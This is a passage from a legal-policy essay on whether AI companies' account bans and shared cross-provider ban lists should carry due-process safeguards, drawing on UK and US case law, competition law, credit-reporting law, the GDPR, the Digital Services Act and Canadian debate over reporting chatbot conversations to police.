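Companies usually ban users first and consider appeals afterwards. British nurses challenged the same sequence in *Royal College of Nursing v Home Secretary* (2010), a case about government lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. For some offences, officials had to bar a person automatically and only then invite them to explain why they should be taken off the list. One nurse had accepted a police caution for leaving a child at home alone. The High Court held that barring people before hearing them violated their rights to a fair hearing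 and to respect for private life, because they could lose their jobs while officials considered their case. It did not require a face-to-face hearing every time. Parliament changed the law in 2012 so that people in this position can normally respond before they are barred.

American courts also prefer an earlier hearing but allow exceptions. In 2001, a federal appeals court ruled that the State Department must normally warn organisations before designating them as terrorist groups, unless it can show a need for surprise. The US Treasury acted before any hearing in February 2006, when it froze the assets of KindHearts, a charity it was investigating over alleged links to Hamas. It sent the charity none of its evidence for more than a year. KindHearts replied with 28 pages of argument and 1,369 pages of evidence, which the Treasury then misplaced, according to Judge Brown's opinion. A court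 held that KindHearts had received neither proper notice nor a prompt hearing.

An AI company often can't wait to close an account, since a user who is extorting a hospital could do a great deal of damage in the two weeks before a hearing. But the company could close the account immediately and wait to tell other companies until the user has had time to respond, except where the danger is immediate. Some scammers would move to a competitor in the meantime, but many mistakes would be kept from spreading to other companies.

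Even a correct listing may need to be reviewed years later. *R (F) v Home Secretary* (2010) concerned a boy who had raped a six-year-old when he was 11, and a man who had sexually assaulted his daughter. British law put anyone sentenced to at least 30 months for such an offence on the police register for life, with no chance of review. The UK Supreme Court accepted that registration was a legitimate way to prevent crime. But it held that refusing any review was a disproportionate interference with private life, because at least some offenders could show that they no longer posed a significant risk. The court did not order anyone's removal. Parliament then allowed people to ask for a review after 15 years, or after eight if they were under 18 when registration began.

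The British ruling differs from the Connecticut one mainly because the British claimants challenged the rule itself, whereas the American registrant challenged only the procedure. The American court therefore took the state's rule as given. Likewise, an AI company's appeal process that covers only whether the user broke the rules would not review whether a ban should last for life.

### Court orders against using AI

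Courts have banned a few people from using AI tools. In February 2024, magistrates in Poole, in southern England, sentenced Anthony Dover for making more than 1,000 indecent images of children and imposed a five-year sexual harm prevention order, the Guardian reported that April. The order barred him from using AI tools that generate images or text unless the police gave permission, and specifically mentioned "nudifying" websites and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

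Such an order has most of the safeguards that a company's ban lacks. It follows a conviction, and a judge or magistrates must find it necessary to protect people from sexual harm. The person can argue against the terms, appeal, or later ask the court to change the order. The order is also in effect a cross-provider ban, since it applies to every company's tools without the companies having to agree. It covers even open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion, which no company could stop the person from using.

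Enforcement also differs, because the order doesn't block Dover's accounts and AI companies aren't automatically told about it. The police have to discover any breach, for instance by checking his devices, and he then faces up to five years in prison. This is closer to registration than to an account ban, because someone keeps watching him. But it depends on police time, and it is available only after someone has come before a court, which few misusers do.

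It is unclear how many similar orders courts have made since, because magistrates' courts don't routinely publish them. Dover's order may become hard to obey because it is so broad. In 2024, a person could easily avoid tools that generate text, but these tools are now built into search engines, phones and office software. A ban limited to generating images would be easier to obey and would cover most of what worried the court.

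### Whether hearings are too slow and reveal too much

Companies have two serious objections to giving banned users this kind of process, the first being the workload. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. If each took half an hour, the company would need about 220 full-time staff to decide them, and far more to spend as long on each ban that nobody appealed. Most of those unappealed bans don't justify the expense, especially bans on bulk fake accounts whose owners will never reply.

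Under *Mathews*, the procedure required varies from case to case. A short written appeal may be enough for a user who loses one free account, since the loss is small, but a ban that every company will apply harms the user much more and should get a fuller review. If a company shared only its 5,000 most serious bans from a six-month period, about 11 people could review them in the same amount of time, spending two hours on each.

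The second objection is that giving reasons helps misusers. A scammer who learns that the company linked his accounts through his payment card will use a different card next time. Courts have taken this kind of concern seriously, and have sometimes allowed the government to give almost no explanation. In a case decided in 2004, two foreign pilots lost their US licences without learning the factual basis, which was classified. The judges upheld the decision because the pilots mainly wanted to fly foreign aircraft abroad, and the government feared that terrorists would use planes as weapons.

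The no-fly cases suggest that officials overestimate how much they need to hide. For years, the government refused to tell people whether they were on the list. After it lost in court in 2014, it was able to describe the allegations against three of the four remaining plaintiffs in some detail. An AI company should usually find this easier, because the user already knows what he typed. It could tell him that it banned him for a request he made on 3 May for phishing emails aimed at a bank's customers, without revealing how it detected the request. If someone else had been using his account, he could say so.

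Some cases are harder because the evidence consists of links between accounts, and any useful explanation would expose the method. The company could show the full file to an independent reviewer bound to secrecy, much like the lawyer with security clearance in Judge Brown's ruling. The reviewer could check whether the evidence supports the ban, but wouldn't know the user's side. For example, a reviewer who saw that two accounts shared a device might not realise that it was a computer in a public library.

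## What law would govern a ban list kept by AI companies

In the United States, constitutional due process rules bind governments, not private companies such as AI providers. A company can usually close an account under its terms of service without a hearing, because users accepted those terms when they signed up. A shared list is legally riskier than a single company's ban because other laws apply when competitors act together or pass on information about people.

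### When the government is behind a ban

US courts treat a private company's decision as the government's only in narrow circumstances. In 2019, the Supreme Court decided a case about a non-profit that ran New York City's public access television channels and had suspended two producers after they made a film criticising it. The Court held, five to four, that running the channels didn't make the non-profit part of the government, so the producers had no free speech claim against it. Under an earlier case, a state is responsible for a private decision if it coerced the company or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the state's.

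In the 1950s, Rhode Island set up a commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited them to ask what they had done about the listed titles. The Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional in 1963, and in 2024 it unanimously confirmed that officials may not use threats to make private companies punish speech for them. If an official sent AI companies a list of users to exclude and hinted at penalties for refusing, those users would have a good claim against the official, though probably a weaker one against the companies.

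The operator of a list could also count as part of the government even if the companies contributing to it did not. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that the US clearinghouse for child abuse material was a governmental entity, largely because Congress had given it special duties and powers. Constitutional limits on searches therefore applied when the clearinghouse opened an email that AOL had forwarded. A ban list that Congress created, or that police helped to run, might also have to meet constitutional standards.

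Demis Hassabis's suggestion of a standards body modeled on FINRA raises a related problem. In 2024, another appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission could review the decision. The court reasoned that FINRA, a private body, was probably using government power without enough supervision. An AI regulator that could bar people from every chatbot would face the same objection.

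### When competitors may refuse the same customer

Under US competition law, each company may generally choose its own customers, but an agreement between competitors about whom to refuse can be illegal. Two old Supreme Court cases show the difference between legal and illegal refusals.

In the first case, cement makers told each other about builders who seemed to be cheating. Builders could reserve cement for a particular job at a fixed price, and some ordered far more than the job needed when prices rose. The makers shared details of these orders, and of customers who paid late, but did not agree on how to respond. In 1925 the Court held that this was lawful.

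The second case concerned dress designers who refused to sell to shops that also stocked cheap copies of their designs. Their guild kept a card index of uncooperative shops and ran tribunals, with a right of appeal, to decide whether a dress was a copy. In 1941, the Court ruled the boycott illegal. The designers had no right to set up a private legal system to punish copying, even if the copying was unlawful and the guild's procedures were careful.

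Companies that share signals but decide separately are in much the same position as the cement makers, while a strict shared blocklist looks more like the guild's card index. Courts have become less severe since 1941 and now condemn a joint refusal automatically only in limited cases, typically where the companies have market power or control something the excluded business needs to compete. Otherwise they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits and ask whether a less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same benefits. Lantern's rule that each company must investigate for itself is an obvious example of such an arrangement, so AI companies using a strict shared blocklist would have to explain why that rule wasn't good enough.

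Safety is not a complete defence. In 1978, the Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members had to avoid competing on price because cheap engineering could be dangerous. AI companies would do better to argue that a list helps them offer more useful services, for instance by letting them relax safeguards for users who aren't on it.

An ordinary banned user would struggle to win such a case because he would have to show that the ban harmed competition, not only himself. Excluding a few thousand scammers hardly affects the market for chatbots. The companies' joint work against model copying is riskier because the customers they want to exclude are rival AI developers. A joint refusal to supply competitors is the kind of boycott competition law most clearly targets, though stopping fraud is a legitimate reason to refuse someone. That risk may be why the Frontier Model Forum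 asked Congress for guidance on the work against copying.

A fair procedure matters less to whether an exclusion is legal than one might expect. The New York Stock Exchange had told its members to cut their telephone lines to a Texas bond dealer. In 1963, the Supreme Court held the exchange liable because it had refused to tell him why and had given him no chance to respond. But the Court later explained that that ruling depended on the exchange's special role under securities law, and that the lack of a hearing doesn't by itself make an exclusion illegal.

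In 2006, the EU's top court held that lenders could normally share a register of borrowers if the market wasn't highly concentrated, the register didn't reveal which lender had supplied each entry, and every lender could join on equal terms. A list run by the leading AI developers might fail the first condition. The second would also be awkward to meet, because a company that receives a signal often needs to ask the sender what happened.

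### Whether the list operator is a credit bureau

An industry association that ran a ban list could qualify as a reporting agency under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act. Under the Act, a "consumer report" can include information about someone's character, reputation or way of life, if the recipient is expected to use it to decide whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or certain other transactions. An organization that regularly gathers such information for others is a reporting agency, whether it charges fees or works as a non-profit cooperative.

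The nearest existing example is ChexSystems, which collects reports of bank accounts closed for reasons such as suspected fraud. Banks consult it before opening an account for a new customer. It operates as a reporting agency, so people can ask for their file and dispute what is in it.

An AI list might still fall outside the Act. The "other transactions" include those a consumer begins with a business, but courts have sometimes read this part narrowly, and it is unclear whether signing up for a free chatbot would count. Access for business purposes probably would not count. The Act also exempts a company that reports only its own dealings with a customer. OpenAI could tell Anthropic about a user it had banned without becoming a reporting agency, but an operator that pooled reports from both companies could not use this exemption.

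A disclaimer would not necessarily exempt a ban list from the Act. Spokeo, a website that sold profiles of people, told customers not to use them for hiring or other purposes the Act covers. The Federal Trade Commission said Spokeo had marketed the profiles to recruiters anyway, and the company paid $800,000 in 2012 to settle the case.

If the Act did apply, it would create several duties:

- The operator must use reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible.
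- It must show people their files when they ask.
- It must investigate disputes, usually within 30 days, and delete anything it can't verify.
- A company that refuses someone because of a report must say so and name the operator.

Such a list could not stay as confidential as Lantern. The operator would also need to be able to delete entries itself, whereas in Lantern only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it. If the operator wilfully violated someone's rights, that person could claim $100 to $1,000 without proving a financial loss, although the TransUnion ruling would keep many such claims out of federal court.

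### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not the list counts as a credit bureau. A company needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data, and the most plausible here is "legitimate interests". The company must have a genuine aim, such as preventing fraud, the processing must be necessary for that aim, and the user's rights must not outweigh it. Sharing a few serious cases could pass this test. Sharing every ban would probably fail, because most bans have nothing to do with danger to other companies.

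The GDPR also addresses two weaknesses of shared lists. A company that receives someone's data from another source must normally tell the person within a month, unless this would seriously undermine the purpose of processing the data. A company that corrects or erases an entry must notify everyone who received it, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

Article 10 is a greater obstacle. Private organisations may process data about criminal convictions and offences only where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. An entry for child abuse material or extortion is an accusation of a crime, even if no court has heard the case. The EU's top court held in 2019 that information about criminal proceedings is covered even if the person turns out to be innocent. It is less clear how far this extends to a company's own suspicions, and national rules differ.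 In the Netherlands, companies that want to share a blacklist containing such data generally need a permit from the data protection authority. AI companies could record only that a user "broke the rules", but recipients would then learn almost nothing from the entry.

Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The most important ruling on it arose after a lender refused a German woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score but withheld the details of the calculation as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

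In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument. The German court had found that a bank given a low score refused the loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that the score was itself an automated decision because it played a determining role in what the bank did. The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

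The same gap would open if company B refused everyone whom company A's classifier had banned. Under the ruling, A's ban could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if B's refusal affected the user seriously enough. Losing all chatbots at once very likely would, at least for someone who needs AI for work, though losing one of several might not. The CJEU reads Article 22 as forbidding such decisions, whether or not the person objects, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Even under an exception, the person must have appropriate safeguards, including ways to have a human look at the decision and to contest it.

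Companies could avoid Article 22 by having someone properly review each ban before sharing it, since the decision would no longer be solely automated. But if software combined several companies' reviewed bans into a risk score, the score could still count as an automated decision if other companies nearly always followed it.

Trade secrecy also offers AI companies limited protection. A 2025 case concerned an Austrian mobile phone operator that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a regulator or court should weigh any claim of trade secrecy. A chatbot subscription costs about the same or more, so it may not help AI companies much to argue that the sum at stake is small.

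These rules may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would significantly alter the treatment of automated decisions, according to Steptoe's *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection*. The amendments would also make the definition of personal data depend on whether each recipient can identify the person. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The proposal still has to go through negotiations. The narrower definition would hardly help a list of hashed email addresses, because the recipients' purpose is to match them to people they know.

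### How Cifas handles listings

Cifas, the British fraud database, shows that a private list of suspects can operate under rules like these, since Britain kept the GDPR's main provisions after Brexit. But British law specifically allows members of anti-fraud organisations to share certain sensitive data to prevent fraud, and an AI ban list would lack that legal basis for most kinds of misuse.

Under Cifas's standard of proof, a member can list someone only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime. The evidence must be clear and rigorous enough that the member could confidently report the person to the police. If a student's bank account received stolen money, for example, the bank would need evidence that the student knowingly took part. The conduct must also fit one of Cifas's defined categories.

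If AI companies adopted this standard, the list would be short and fairly reliable. But it would probably have left out Jesse Van Rootselaar, because OpenAI's reviewers didn't think her conversations justified a police report. A list meant to catch people before they become violent needs a lower standard of proof.

Cifas members must tell customers in advance that they may share fraud data and check the database. They are not supposed to refuse an applicant automatically because of an entry, and should make their own enquiries. Even so, people with entries often struggle to open a bank account. Some learn of their entry only after a bank turns them down and they ask Cifas for the data it holds on them.

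Someone who disputes an entry first complains to the member that made it, then can ask Cifas to review the case. If the member is a financial firm, the person can also go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free complaints body that can order the firm to remove the entry. The firm must comply if the person accepts the decision. The ombudsman has ordered banks to remove entries when they had never asked the customer for an explanation or couldn't show dishonesty. AI companies would find this outside check the hardest part to copy on their own, because no comparable body can order them to withdraw a listing. Complaints about members outside the financial sector must go to Cifas, the data protection regulator or the courts.

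### Whether the Digital Services Act covers chatbots

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has the most detailed rules on account bans, but which rules apply depends on the type of service. The DSA regulates "intermediary services", which include hosting services that store information for users. Online platforms are hosting services that also make this information available to the public. The table is based on the text adopted by the Council of the EU and the European Parliament.

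| Article | Duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Apply the terms of service objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' rights | All intermediary services |
| 17 | Give specific reasons for closing an account, including the facts and any use of automation | Hosting services |
| 18 | Tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety | Hosting services |
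| 20 | Offer free appeals for at least six months, which software alone may not decide | Online platforms |
| 21 | Take part in outside dispute settlement | Online platforms |
| 23 | After a warning, suspend people who often post clearly illegal content, for a reasonable period | Online platforms |

Small companies are mostly exempt from the last three. Under Article 21, the user chooses a certified independent body, which normally decides within 90 days. The body's decision isn't binding, but a platform that loses pays the fees. Article 23 requires companies to consider how often someone broke the law, how serious the violations were and, if they can tell, what the person intended. They must temporarily suspend repeat offenders, but the article doesn't forbid permanent bans under a company's own terms.

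On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first such decision about an AI chatbot. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls it a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing the service's risks to users' fundamental rights. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* points out that the Commission looked at what the service does rather than what it is called, so other chatbots with web search could also be designated if they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU.

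ChatGPT's status as a search engine doesn't clearly give banned users the protections of Articles 17, 20, 21 or 23, because the DSA never says whether search engines are hosting services. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argued before the designation that they are. They also think ChatGPT stores prompts at its users' request, which would make it a hosting service whether or not search engines are. They consider it partly an online platform as well, because users can publish custom versions of ChatGPT for others to find. Other scholars they cite object that ChatGPT produces most of the text itself, and so does more than store what users provide.

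The argument about custom versions seems sound, but it might give a right of appeal only to people banned over something they published that way. Someone who lost an account over a private conversation would have to rely on the argument about stored prompts, which is plausible for Article 17 because users expect their conversations to be there when they come back. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) consider the status of the chat function still open. About 159 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search each month, but they are only part of ChatGPT's user base.

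Even if all these articles applied, they would leave a gap where a shared list does the most harm. Articles 17 and 20 concern restrictions that a company imposes because of information the user provided. On a plain reading, they would cover a user whom company A banned over his prompts, but not one whom company B refused at sign-up because of A's listing. The refused user would have to rely on the GDPR to find out from B what had happened.

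### Legal protection for companies that share

Companies that share information about users also risk being sued by them. Falsely telling competitors that someone makes child abuse material is defamatory, although US law often protects honest warnings between businesses with a common interest. A 1986 US law also restricts when email and similar services may disclose the contents of customers' messages, but it lets those services give other companies basic account details. How this law applies to chatbots is unsettled. If it does apply, companies could share an accusation more easily than the conversation a recipient would need to check it.

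The Frontier Model Forum wrote in May 2026 that information sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear liability, regulatory penalties or a competitive disadvantage. It asked for clearer legal frameworks and protections but did not propose specific wording. It also warned that companies would share less with each other if doing so triggered a duty to report the information to the government.

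The main existing US protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It covers voluntary sharing of cyber threat information with the government and between companies, and provides limited protection from liability and competition law, according to APPA, an association of public utilities. It would protect only some of a ban list, because its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that merely breaks a consumer service's terms, and companies must remove personal information that isn't directly related to a threat. The act might cover details of an account used to attack a hospital's network, but it would not cover details of someone who asked a chatbot about shooting people.

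The Act has also become unreliable. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress then revived it with a series of short extensions (Hunton, *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*). In February, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) noted that the lapses and short renewals made it difficult for companies to plan. In September, the House of Representatives approved another extension, but only until 11 December 2026 (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). Unless Congress acts again, the protection will end by that date.

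Protecting companies from lawsuits would encourage them to share more, but it would also remove one of their reasons to be accurate. The Fair Credit Reporting Act is a reasonable compromise. It shields reporting agencies and their sources from many defamation and privacy claims unless they acted with malice or intent to injure, and in return it gives people access to their files and a way to correct them. Legislators could offer AI companies similar protection if they notify the people they list and investigate disputes.

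### Canada's debate over reporting to the police

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian ministers considered including chatbots in a planned law on online harms. The main question was when a company should have to report a conversation to the police, not whether it should tell its competitors. *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026) reports that Emily Laidlaw, a law professor who advises the government on online safety, supports including chatbots but wants Parliament to define the reporting threshold very narrowly. Police would receive intimate conversations from people who planned nothing if slight suspicion were enough, but companies might miss the next attack if they had to wait for strong evidence.

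Article 18 of the DSA sets a fairly low threshold for reporting. A hosting service must report any information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life has happened or is likely to happen, even if it doesn't believe the crime is imminent. OpenAI's reviewers had to believe a crime was imminent before they would contact the police about Van Rootselaar. Under a rule like Article 18, OpenAI would have found it much harder to justify not reporting her, though the reviewers could still have concluded that she was writing fiction.

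Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, told Osman that governments that gain the power to demand personal information always find another reason to use it. Taylor Owen, another of the government's advisers, answered that companies already monitor people's conversations, and that the public doesn't know who sees them or on what terms. Both concerns are reasonable, and Owen's is a reason to regulate what companies do with the information as well as when they report it. Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative member of Parliament, had already proposed a bill that would require a judge's approval for access to personal information. Judges could not review millions of bans, only the small number of cases in which a company wanted to identify a user to others.

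British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation connected with the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the company has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). If the court sides with OpenAI, regulators may struggle to check how companies decide whom to ban or report, unless legislators give them clearer powers to demand the records.
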